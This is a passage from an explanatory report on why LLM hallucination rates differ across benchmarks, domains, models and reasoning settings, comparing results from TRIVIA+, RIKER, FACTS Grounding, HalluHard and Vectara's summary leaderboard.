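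In the test above, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were 14% for *a* and 40% for *b*. If a short excerpt is sufficient for half of the questions, the overall rate is 27%. If the full document is sufficient for 80% of them, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the overall rate drops to about 19%. Both *a* and *b* would have to rise by a factor of about 1.4 to bring it back to 27%.

Adding text stops helping once the source contains what most questions need. In the three datasets that Joren and colleagues examined, the share of questions with enough text to answer them rose modestly when they increased the text limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all when they increased it to 10,000.

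## Why do some domains have higher rates than others?

Hallucination rates seem to differ between domains mainly because benchmarks use different kinds of questions in each one. In TRIVIA+, rates range from 14% for CovidQA to 50% for DROP, but these datasets differ in much more than subject. Most DROP questions require a calculation or a comparison, while CovidQA questions ask for something an article states. The datasets also differ in how the source is laid out, whether it contains the answer, how long the answer needs to be, and how much of it a model can produce without the source.

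### What the five TRIVIA+ datasets ask

The datasets' questions come from different kinds of people. Crowd workers wrote DROP's questions with the passage in front of them. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took questions from 14 quiz websites and only then searched for documents that might answer them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used queries that people had typed into Google, and *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) used queries from Bing. CovidQA's questions come from *COVID-QA* (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020), for which 15 biomedical experts marked passages in scientific articles and wrote questions that those passages answer.

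The rows run from the highest rate in TRIVIA+ to the lowest:

| Dataset | Source | Typical question | Is the answer in the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a Wikipedia passage of about 200 words | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | almost always |
| TriviaQA | web pages or Wikipedia articles, about 2,900 words on average | Which 1961 film did the Dodecanese Campaign inspire? | for 75–80% of questions |
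| Natural Questions | a whole Wikipedia page | how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio | annotators marked one for 49% |
| MS MARCO | about ten passages from web pages | will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada | not always |
| CovidQA | a scientific article, about 6,100 tokens on average | What is the size of the PEDV genome? | yes |

(The CovidQA question appears in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025). PEDV is a coronavirus that infects pigs.)

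Subject matter explains little of this ranking. DROP and Natural Questions both use Wikipedia, yet their hallucination rates are 20 points apart. Sources that lack the answer can't be the main explanation either, because the two datasets whose sources almost always contain it have the highest and the lowest rates.

### Counting and arithmetic

Dua and colleagues designed DROP's questions to be hard. They chose passages full of numbers and accepted a question only if BiDAF, a question-answering model of the time, got it wrong. In a sample of 350 questions, 29% needed subtraction, 17% counting and 12% addition. Two thirds of the answers in the training data are numbers.

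One passage says that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", which appears in the passage, but the correct answer is $4.3 million. To answer the question about field goals, a model has to find every field goal in the passage and count them for each kicker. If it overlooks one or two, it can name the wrong kicker.

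Chen and colleagues count such mistakes as hallucinations. Their guidelines told annotators to work out a number themselves if the article made that possible, then label the sentence "Supported" or "Contradicted" accordingly. By contrast, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, treat 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning, which they want to measure separately from hallucination. Under their definition, many of DROP's errors would not count as hallucinations.

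Calculation could explain the whole gap between DROP and the other datasets. If models hallucinate on DROP's non-numerical questions as often as they do on Natural Questions (29% of the time), they would have to hallucinate on 61% of the numerical ones to reach 50% overall. A rate of 61% is believable for models of that period, but Chen and colleagues don't report the two types of question separately, and their filter may have changed the share of numerical questions.

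Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found a similar figure in real conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, they labelled 800 answers that chatbots gave to users in 2023 and found hallucinations in 31% of all the answers and 60% of those about maths and numbers. The users' messages averaged only 20 tokens, so few can have included a source text, and the study defined hallucination more broadly than TRIVIA+ did. The two figures therefore measure different things, but both fit the idea that calculation was an unusually common cause of error.

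Current models are much better at arithmetic than those Chen and colleagues tested, so the gap between DROP's higher hallucination rate and the other datasets' rates may well have shrunk. It could disappear without any change in how faithfully models report what a text says.

### When the source doesn't settle the question

Joshi and colleagues kept a document for TriviaQA if the correct answer appeared somewhere in it, which doesn't guarantee that the document answers the question. For example, a question might ask which film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied operation in the Second World War. A web page could describe the correct film, *The Guns of Navarone*, without mentioning the campaign. If a model then supplied the title from memory, the answer would still be a hallucination because the document doesn't support it.

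Joshi and colleagues had a person try to answer the questions from the documents alone. The documents were sufficient for 80% of the questions paired with Wikipedia articles and 75% of those paired with web pages. We would expect models to fall back on memory for the rest. But TRIVIA+ probably contains few correct answers from memory, because a short answer with the right title overlaps with the reference, so the filter removes it but keeps wrong guesses.

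In Natural Questions, annotators found a passage that answered the question on only 49% of the pages. The other 51% includes pages where the question was unclear or the answer was spread over several paragraphs, so fewer than 51% of the pages lack an answer. If the question is how far Chardon is from Cleveland and the page on Chardon doesn't say, a model might supply a distance from memory or use the distance to some other city.

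People disagree about what these pages support. Four experts checked a sample of the passages that annotators had marked as answers, and judged 59% clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong. The hallucination rate on a dataset like this therefore depends partly on how leniently a grader decides whether the source supports an answer.

MS MARCO's queries are also often vague. For example, one query is about whether a newcomer qualifies for OSAP, a student aid programme in Ontario. According to one of the supplied passages, applicants must be Canadian citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. The answer therefore depends on the newcomer's status, and the passage supports neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no". Bajaj and colleagues report that even their human editors sometimes found such questions difficult.

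We might expect missing answers to raise the rates for these three datasets, but we can't calculate the effect in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues needed a reference answer for each question to apply their filter, so they may have left out many questions that have none. They asked annotators to tick a box if the article didn't contain the answer, but they don't report how often annotators ticked it in each dataset.

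Questions whose answers are missing from the context can also lower the hallucination rate, because a correct refusal counts as faithful. A dataset with many unanswerable questions could therefore have a high rate with a model that guesses and a low one with a model that abstains.

### Why CovidQA might have the lowest rate

CovidQA has a low hallucination rate even though its sources are long and technical, probably partly because of how Möller and colleagues built it. Each question started from a piece of text that an expert had already marked, so the answer is in the article and the model can usually copy it.

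The wording of CovidQA's questions may also help models. Möller and colleagues followed the method of SQuAD, an earlier dataset whose annotators also wrote questions from marked text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that SQuAD's annotators often borrowed words from the paragraph they were looking at. If CovidQA's experts did the same, a model could find the right place by matching words. Matching words works less well with TriviaQA, whose questions were written before anyone chose the documents. In a sample of TriviaQA questions paired with Wikipedia articles, Joshi and colleagues found that 41% used synonyms for words in the evidence and 69% had a different sentence structure from the evidence.

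Models can still get CovidQA questions wrong. For example, an article about several coronaviruses may give several genome sizes, and a model could report the wrong one. Longer sources make this kind of mistake more likely. CovidQA contributes only 139 answers to TRIVIA+, so its true hallucination rate could be close to MS MARCO's.

### How long an answer the question calls for

MS MARCO has the second-lowest hallucination rate in TRIVIA+, even though a classifier labelled 53% of its questions as requests for a description, which often need a sentence or more. If errors are spread evenly through an answer, longer answers are more likely to contain at least one, so these questions should raise the rate. But describing something in the words of a passage may be easier than calculating or picking out one exact fact, and a description can be correctly worded in many ways.

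Answer length also affects which answers got into TRIVIA+. For the Bing query "tablespoon in cup", MS MARCO has a short answer, "16", and a rewritten one, "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." With the common version of ROUGE, a correct answer must have at least 20 words to pass the filter if the reference is "16", but at least 134 if the reference is the longer sentence and the answer includes all of it.

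DROP has the highest rate and CovidQA the lowest, even though this effect should lower the rate for DROP, whose references are often a single number, and raise it for CovidQA, whose references average 14 words. Perhaps many of the CovidQA answers that passed were refusals, which count as faithful, or brief correct answers in different words. Chen and colleagues publish nothing that would confirm this or rule it out.

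### One dataset, three rates

If a hallucination rate belonged to a domain, it should stay roughly the same when another team uses the same questions. MS MARCO provides a test, because three benchmarks draw on it. Chen and colleagues list the rates for the other two alongside their own:

| Benchmark with MS MARCO questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ (MS MARCO part) | 18.1% |
| RAGTruth (question-answering part) | 29.1% |
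| Dolly (NC) | 44.5% |

The highest rate is almost two and a half times the lowest, though all three benchmarks use web searches and web passages. The benchmarks differ in their models, choice of questions and labelling. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is nearly as large as the gap between MS MARCO and DROP within TRIVIA+.

An uneven mix of models could also produce differences between the TRIVIA+ datasets, as it could between the length groups. If each of the three models had the same rate on every dataset, a dataset's rate could be anywhere from the unnamed model's 18.4% to Mixtral's 42.6%, depending only on which models answered. The rates for MS MARCO, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are within that range or within one percentage point of it, and CovidQA's confidence interval overlaps it. DROP's confidence interval lies entirely above the range, so its questions must have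 been harder for the models than those in the other datasets.

### Law

Commercial legal research tools search a database of legal documents and write an answer from what they find. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) summarises a test in which researchers asked three of these tools more than 200 questions each. Some questions were about legal doctrine or recent changes in the law, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false premise. The researchers wrote the questions by hand and registered their plan in advance.

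Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on more than 34%. These are natural rates, since the tools were not prompted to make mistakes, but the questions were meant to be challenging and may be harder than a lawyer's usual ones. The tools may also have changed in the more than two years since they were tested.

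The twofold gap between two products of one company is too large to be due to chance with 200 questions each. Both were tested on law, so the hallucination rate for a domain can differ between products even on the same set of questions.

These figures also don't measure the same thing as TRIVIA+. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. If the tool had found an old judgment and reported it accurately, the answer would be faithful under the TRIVIA+ definition, but it counts as a hallucination here because the search picked the wrong document.

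Choosing the wrong source is a serious problem in law, where the right authority depends on the place and the date. A judgment can match a question almost word for word and still not apply. Stanford HAI cites this as one reason legal AI tools fail. This may distinguish law from many other subjects, but it affects the choice of source much more than how faithfully a model reports a source it has been given.

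### Finance

PHANTOM, a well-known finance dataset, doesn't show how often models hallucinate naturally, because its hallucinated answers were written on purpose. Its questions are about documents that companies and investment funds file with the US regulator, such as annual reports and notices of major events. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the dataset's builders took passages of about 500 tokens and had a Llama model write a faithful answer and a hallucinated one to each question. They then surrounded the passages with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens.

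Chen, Zhu and Wang examined 15,443 of these pairs. Half of the answers are hallucinated because each pair contains one hallucinated answer and one that isn't. This 50% therefore doesn't measure how often models go wrong with company filings, though it would look the same as DROP's 50% in a table of benchmarks. The 50% rate in HaluEval, the older collection of deliberately wrong answers, doesn't measure how often models go wrong either.

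PHANTOM classifies 81% of its hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source, 18% as unverifiable information and under 1% as contradictions. One model generated these hallucinations when it was required to produce false answers, so the percentages may not match the errors models make in finance when they are asked for correct answers.

The written hallucinations are also longer than the faithful answers, a difference unrelated to finance. They average 77 words, against 35. Three quarters of them have at least 55 words, while three quarters of the faithful answers have 55 or fewer. A detector could therefore do fairly well on PHANTOM just by counting words.

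Chen, Zhu and Wang also had a model write nine kinds of error, such as a wrong date or an invented regulation, and checked each result. Between 66% and 100% of the attempts produced the intended error, depending on the kind. These percentages measure how well the model followed instructions to make mistakes, so they aren't hallucination rates either.

Measuring a natural hallucination rate requires models that are trying to answer correctly. FAITH, a benchmark that Chen, Zhu and Wang mention, meets this requirement by hiding details that a model has to restore from the tables in large companies' annual reports.

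### Medicine, and what happens when there is no source

Hallucination rates for medicine vary widely between benchmarks. CovidQA, a medical dataset, has the lowest rate in the TRIVIA+ table, but in HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 86% of its claims about medical guidelines, a higher rate than in any of the other three domains.

The explanation is that HalluHard doesn't give the model a source to answer from. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model added two follow-up questions to each conversation. The model under test had to cite sources for its claims. A judge then searched the web for each cited source and checked whether it existed and supported the model's claims. For a question about a medical guideline, a model without web access had to recall both the guideline and its contents.

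Fan and colleagues also tested some models with web search:

| Hallucination rate | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

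The coding column isn't comparable with the others because it gives the share of responses with an error, while they give the share of claims. Across the other three domains, web search reduced the gap between Claude's highest and lowest rates from 41 percentage points to four. Most of the apparent difference between medicine and law came from how much Claude could recall in enough detail to cite.

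For GPT-5.2, a 17-point gap remained. Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT cites research papers more often, while Claude cites more encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from a link, so GPT could find the right paper but not read the part it needed. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 28% to 6%, but 52% of its claims still had content that the cited source didn't support. The gap is more likely due to the format of the documents than their subject.

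These HalluHard rates can't be compared with those for CovidQA, because a model in HalluHard chooses its own sources even when it has web search, and HalluHard measures hallucinations per claim rather than per answer. Neither benchmark uses patients' records, so neither shows how often a model hallucinates when a doctor asks it about a patient's notes.

### HALoGEN's domains are tasks

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander et al., 2025) reports the widest range, with GPT-4's hallucination score varying from 4% to 86% depending on the task. The benchmark's "domains" are mostly different kinds of work.

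HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts in nine domains. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists several, including importing code packages, attributing scientific claims, writing biographies, finding the factors of numbers and answering questions about US senators. Each domain has its own automatic checker. Summarisation, also one of the nine, gives the model a source to follow, but in most of the others the model has to rely on what it knows or can work out.

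The range from 4% to 86% therefore comes from different tasks scored by different checkers, so it isn't evidence of how subject matter affects hallucination. *HALoGEN* also found that no single domain was a good predictor of how much a model would hallucinate in the others. For grounded answers, this means a low rate on questions about scientific articles is a poor reason to expect a low rate on contracts.

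### What would show a true domain effect

To show that the domain itself affects hallucination rates, a researcher would have to change the domain and keep everything else the same. A comparison of clinical notes with company filings, for example, would need to use the same models, instructions and scoring for both. The documents would have to come in the same lengths. The questions would need the same mix of types, such as finding one figure, comparing two and adding several, and the same share would have to be unanswerable. Ideally, the facts would be invented so that no model could already know them.

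With three kinds of question, three lengths, and answerable and unanswerable versions of each, there are 18 combinations. If *r*(*c*) is the hallucination rate for combination *c* in each subject, and the weights *w* add up to 1, the domain effect is

sum over all *c* of *w*(*c*) × [*r*(*c*) in clinical notes − *r*(*c*) in filings]

This applies the earlier standardisation for length to subjects. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 25% would require about 1,100 independent answers per subject, or roughly 60 for each combination.

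Some features of a subject are hard to match across domains. Filings are full of tables, and rewriting them as prose to match the clinical notes would remove part of what makes them difficult. Deciding which of two judgments is still good law has no close equivalent in a trivia quiz. A controlled comparison would show whether the subject matters when the task is the same. But a lawyer who wants to know how often a tool will fail at legal work needs a test on typical, unaltered legal questions.

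None of the benchmarks described here meets all these conditions. Fan and colleagues come closest on question type, in a separate test with 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science. In the arts and research, they used the same question templates for obscure real items and invented ones. Hallucination depended on whether the item was real or invented, but did not seem to depend on the domain. Models tended to guess about obscure artworks and papers, and to abstain more often when the item was invented.

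That result supports the view that subject matters less than the kind of question, but it is weak evidence about answers based on a source text, because the models answered from memory. Each category also had only 50 questions, so for any one model, a gap of up to about 20 points between two categories could be due to chance.

FACTS Grounding does supply a source and also covers several subject areas. But as Chen and colleagues note, its developers don't release the models' answers or the verdicts on them, so outsiders can't use that data to compare subjects while holding question type and length fixed.

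TRIVIA+ is more promising here because its annotated answers are public. Researchers could sort the questions by the operation they require and compare, say, only simple lookups across domains, using sources of similar length. If the release includes the boxes that annotators ticked for unanswerable questions, the comparison could also account for those. The filter and the small number of CovidQA answers would still limit the comparison. Roig's method of generating documents from a database avoids both problems. New templates could extend it to clinical notes or company accounts while keeping the questions and document lengths the same.

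## Why do some models hallucinate more than others on the same sources?

Some models hallucinate more than others mainly because they respond differently when a source doesn't contain everything needed to answer the question. Some decline to answer, some guess, and some add information from their training data. These habits seem to depend more on how the developer trained a particular version than on the model's size. A model with one of these habits doesn't always have the others, so the same model can rank near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another.

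The model breakdown in TRIVIA+ is weak evidence here because it covers only three old models and the filter may have favoured one of them. RIKER, FACTS Grounding and a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara are larger comparisons and provide better evidence.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig tested all 35 models on the same task with sources of 32,000 tokens, so neither length nor the mix of questions can explain the gaps between them. The models' lowest fabrication rates at any temperature ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78.27% for IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Seven models stayed below 10%, and the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the probe questions.

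We might expect a careful reader to be good both at finding facts and at noticing when one is missing. Here are some of the results for both, where "facts found" is the share of single-document questions that the model answered correctly:

| Model | Facts found | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
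| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 57.4% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B find facts about equally well, but their fabrication rates differ by 46 points. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate, "weakly correlated" abilities.

Across all 35 models, the number of facts found and the fabrication rate have a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.69). Models that find more facts usually fabricate less, partly because the weakest models are bad at both finding facts and avoiding fabrication. But being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. Among the 21 models that found at least 88% of the facts, fabrication rates ranged from 2% to 53%.

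Which ability matters more depends on how often users ask about things that aren't in the documents. Suppose one question in ten has no answer there. Out of 100 questions, Llama 4 Maverick would then fail about three of the answerable ones and invent about three answers, for six failures in total. GLM 4.5 Air would fail about eight answerable questions and invent almost nothing. Maverick comes out ahead, although it fabricates eight times as often on probe questions. GLM 4.5 Air does better only once more than about 18% of the questions are unanswerable. (Some of the failures on answerable questions may be refusals, so this compares all failures, not just hallucinations.)

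### Family, size and version

Roig argues that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. The Llama 3.1 results support this. The 8-billion-parameter version fabricated answers to 40% of probe questions, the 70-billion version to 50% and the 405-billion version to 27%, and even the largest did far worse than most GLM models.

Other families are less consistent. GLM 4.7's rate was 16%, well above those of the other GLM models. The Qwen models' rates ranged from 7% to 57%, a spread about two thirds as wide as the whole panel's. Size clearly mattered among the smaller Qwen models. The original Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had rates of 57%, 27%, 21% and 21%, so there was no further improvement from 14 to 32 billion.

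Comparisons between versions of the same model are the most informative. A later release of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a hallucination rate of 25%, less than half the original's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 26% for V3 to 6% for V3.1. Model family and size can't explain these changes, so differences in training probably do. Roig suspects that the developers of the best models trained them to resist fabrication, but didn't examine how any of the models were built.

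### Temperature and software

Temperature made little difference. At 32,000 tokens, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Choosing the temperature that minimised fabrication, rather than the one that maximised overall accuracy, lowered GLM 4.5's fabrication rate from 1.9% to 1.2% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 53% to 49.5%.

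Roig questions the common practice of setting the temperature to zero to keep a model factual, because a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. But three of the four settings tested were above zero. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally noisy, one of those three would have the lowest rate about three quarters of the time, or in 67 or 68 combinations. The count is therefore no evidence that raising the temperature reduces fabrication.

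The software that runs a model may matter more. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6% of probe questions on servers with Nvidia chips and 14% on servers with AMD chips. The AMD servers ran a version of the software that was about two months older, and Roig suspects that this caused the gap. No other model showed a similar gap. A published rate therefore describes a model together with the setup used to test it.

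### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is closer to ordinary use than RIKER's probe questions. Each model writes long answers to requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Language models acting as judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't do what the user asked, so a failed answer doesn't always contain a hallucination. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers.

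The second version of the test, released in December 2025, uses two judges instead of three, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, runs the tests and keeps some of the prompts private (Google DeepMind, 2025), which makes it harder for developers to train their models on those prompts.

Cheng and colleagues reported scores for 15 models, including these:

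| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | ±3.0 |

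The models in second, third and fourth place are statistically tied, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is probably real. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.9 points if the errors in the two scores are independent.

OpenAI's models show even larger changes between versions. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. In late March 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 was leading Kaggle's board with 76.17%, though newer models have come out since then. That score was 26 points above GPT-5.1's and close enough to Gemini 2.5 Pro's that the gap could be due to chance. Some of the differences between OpenAI's versions might come from settings, such as how long the model reasons before answering.

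### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara tests summaries rather than answers to questions. It gives a model an article, asks for a summary based only on that text, and grades the result with HHEM, a hallucination detector it trained. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara sells the detector, along with a hallucination correction tool and a document search service, so it benefits commercially if people worry about hallucination.

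By 2025, the leading models had similar scores on Vectara's original leaderboard. Late that year, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's roughly 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

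Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, hallucinated at a rate of 13.6%. Models hallucinated more on complex articles than on simple ones.

Rates also tended to rise with article length, the opposite of the trend in TRIVIA+. But the instructions allow a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the article, so longer articles can have longer summaries. This could produce the rise even if every sentence were equally likely to contain a hallucination.

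More recent rates appear in CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells access to the models it ranks. It gives these figures from Vectara's leaderboard as of May 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate in summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% |
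| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Apart from GPT-5.4 Mini, these models have such similar rates that many of the ranks mean little. With about 7,700 articles, two rates near 10% have to differ by almost one percentage point before we can rule out chance. Models with neighbouring ranks, such as GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could easily swap places on another set of articles.

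CodingFleet also concludes that smaller models are often more truthful, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku beat Claude Opus, but in RIKER the smallest models were among the worst. Both results could hold, because a model that adds little of its own to a summary may still answer a question it should decline.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. When Vectara launched the new leaderboard, several reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

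CodingFleet describes this as a "reasoning tax" and claims that reasoning makes hallucination two to three times as common. Its examples include DeepSeek V3.2 at 5.3% against R1 at 11.3%, and Grok 3 at 5.8% against Grok 4 Fast at 20.2%. But these are different models from different dates (R1 came out months before V3.2), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the developers' other changes.

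An earlier set of pairs has the same weakness. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, which uses the original articles, all four reasoning models had higher rates than their ordinary counterparts:

| Ordinary model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B (preview) | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
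| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

With about 1,000 articles, the differences for the OpenAI and Google models are small enough to be due to chance. Only the two Chinese pairs show a clear gap.

CodingFleet argues that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to drift from the source. Vectara had already tested a similar idea by giving V3 the reasoning that R1 wrote for each article and having V3 write the summary. V3's hallucination rate dropped slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, when it should have risen if R1's reasoning were full of invented details. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered its rate to 1.5%. So reasoning text doesn't cause hallucinations in every model that reads it, although R1 might use its own reasoning differently from V3.

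Vectara's alternative explanation is that R1 is "overhelping", or adding facts the reader might like. Given a text about the programme *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts, R1 called it a South Korean show. That is true, but the text doesn't mention the country. In another summary, R1 described "plants" from a "grow house" as cannabis.

Five people then checked 50 pairs of summaries in which the detector had flagged only one of the two:

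| | Hallucinated | True or acceptable additions | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Almost all of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from additions that a reader would accept or welcome. These still count as hallucinations, but R1 was hardly more likely than V3 to make more serious ones. The pairs aren't a random sample, so the counts don't show how common each kind is across R1's summaries.

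The size of the gap also depends heavily on the grader. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares HHEM's grades with those that pairs of language models gave the same summaries, using the FACTS Grounding method. R1's rate was 10.4 points higher than V3's with HHEM, but only 1.1 to 1.4 points higher with the language-model graders. OpenAI's o1 had a higher rate than GPT-4o with HHEM, but a slightly lower one with the language-model graders. One likely reason is that the language-model graders did not count harmless additions as hallucinations.

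The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in a single model. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, asking about situations described in a supplied context:

| Hallucination rate | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, thinking | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by reading the context | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
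| Questions about what would happen next | 19.7% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Thinking more than halved the hallucination rate on the first kind of question but raised it by four or five points on the second. *HalluWorld* suggests that careful reading settles the first kind, while predicting events gives the model more chances to make up plausible intermediate steps. Thinking made almost no difference on a third set, which tested how models handle uncertainty. If the same holds for ordinary documents, reasoning should help a model look up a date in a lease but could hurt when the user asks what a clause would lead to.

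Two other studies looked at reasoning without a source, so they bear less directly on grounded answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. Reasoning models invented more than ordinary ones overall, although they did better when asked only whether the thing existed. Yet more reasoning didn't produce more invention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning than at low, though many replies at the higher levels ran past the length limit.

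*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared each model's answers at different reasoning levels. Longer thinking led some models, such as Grok-3 mini, to hallucinate less and others to hallucinate more. Much of the change depended on whether the model attempted an answer. Longer thinking led some models to abstain and others to answer questions they had previously declined.

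*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) offers some evidence that small reasoning models often contradict the supplied text or go beyond it. It tested them on datasets that included TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The problem was worse in the reasoning than in the final answers, so a correct answer could follow from unfaithful steps. A benchmark that grades only final answers would miss those errors.

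Reasoning models don't score consistently lower on FACTS Grounding either. o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, had the two lowest scores, below GPT-4.1, which doesn't. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, and it had the highest score. How the developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

### What a comparison of models mixes together

Each of the three benchmarks rewards different behaviour:

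| | RIKER's probe questions | FACTS Grounding | Summary leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | questions that the documents can't answer | requests about a document | summaries of an article |
| If the model refuses | correct | usually fails | left out of the rate |
| If it adds a true fact from memory | doesn't arise, as the facts are invented | fails | hallucination |
| Grader | a program | two language models | a trained detector |

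A model that refuses more readily therefore ranks higher on the first benchmark and lower on the second. On the third, refusing helps only if the model refuses the articles it is more likely to get wrong. Vectara publishes the answer rate alongside the hallucination rate for this reason, and its main ranking includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Refusals can still lower the hallucination rate of a model that meets this threshold. Suppose a model refuses 5% of the articles and hallucinates on 5% of the rest. If it would have got all the refused articles wrong, its rate without refusals would be 9.75%.

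Models can differ greatly in how readily they refuse. *From Single to Multi* tested older models on summarising what several documents said about a topic. When the documents didn't cover the topic, GPT-3.5-turbo still produced a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. A test with only answerable requests wouldn't have revealed this difference.

Answer length also affects scores on FACTS Grounding and the summary leaderboard, because both fail an answer for a single unsupported claim. If 2% of sentences contained errors, independently of one another, a model that writes ten sentences would fail almost nine percentage points more often than one that writes five. That is more than the gap between the best and worst models in the May 2026 table. Longer answers may also be more useful, which a hallucination rate doesn't measure. Vectara publishes each model's average summary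 length, so readers can check whether models with higher rates also write longer summaries.

Models also respond differently to the same instruction. Vectara tells models, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model that follows this literally will leave out that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, while another may include it as harmless background. In *From Single to Multi*, most of the errors found in a human check of more than 700 summary points came from models failing to follow the instructions or writing something too generic. In the Balzac study, telling models not to make things up helped ChatGPT-5-mini far more than Gemini or Claude. A different prompt could therefore change the ranking.

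### Do the rankings agree?

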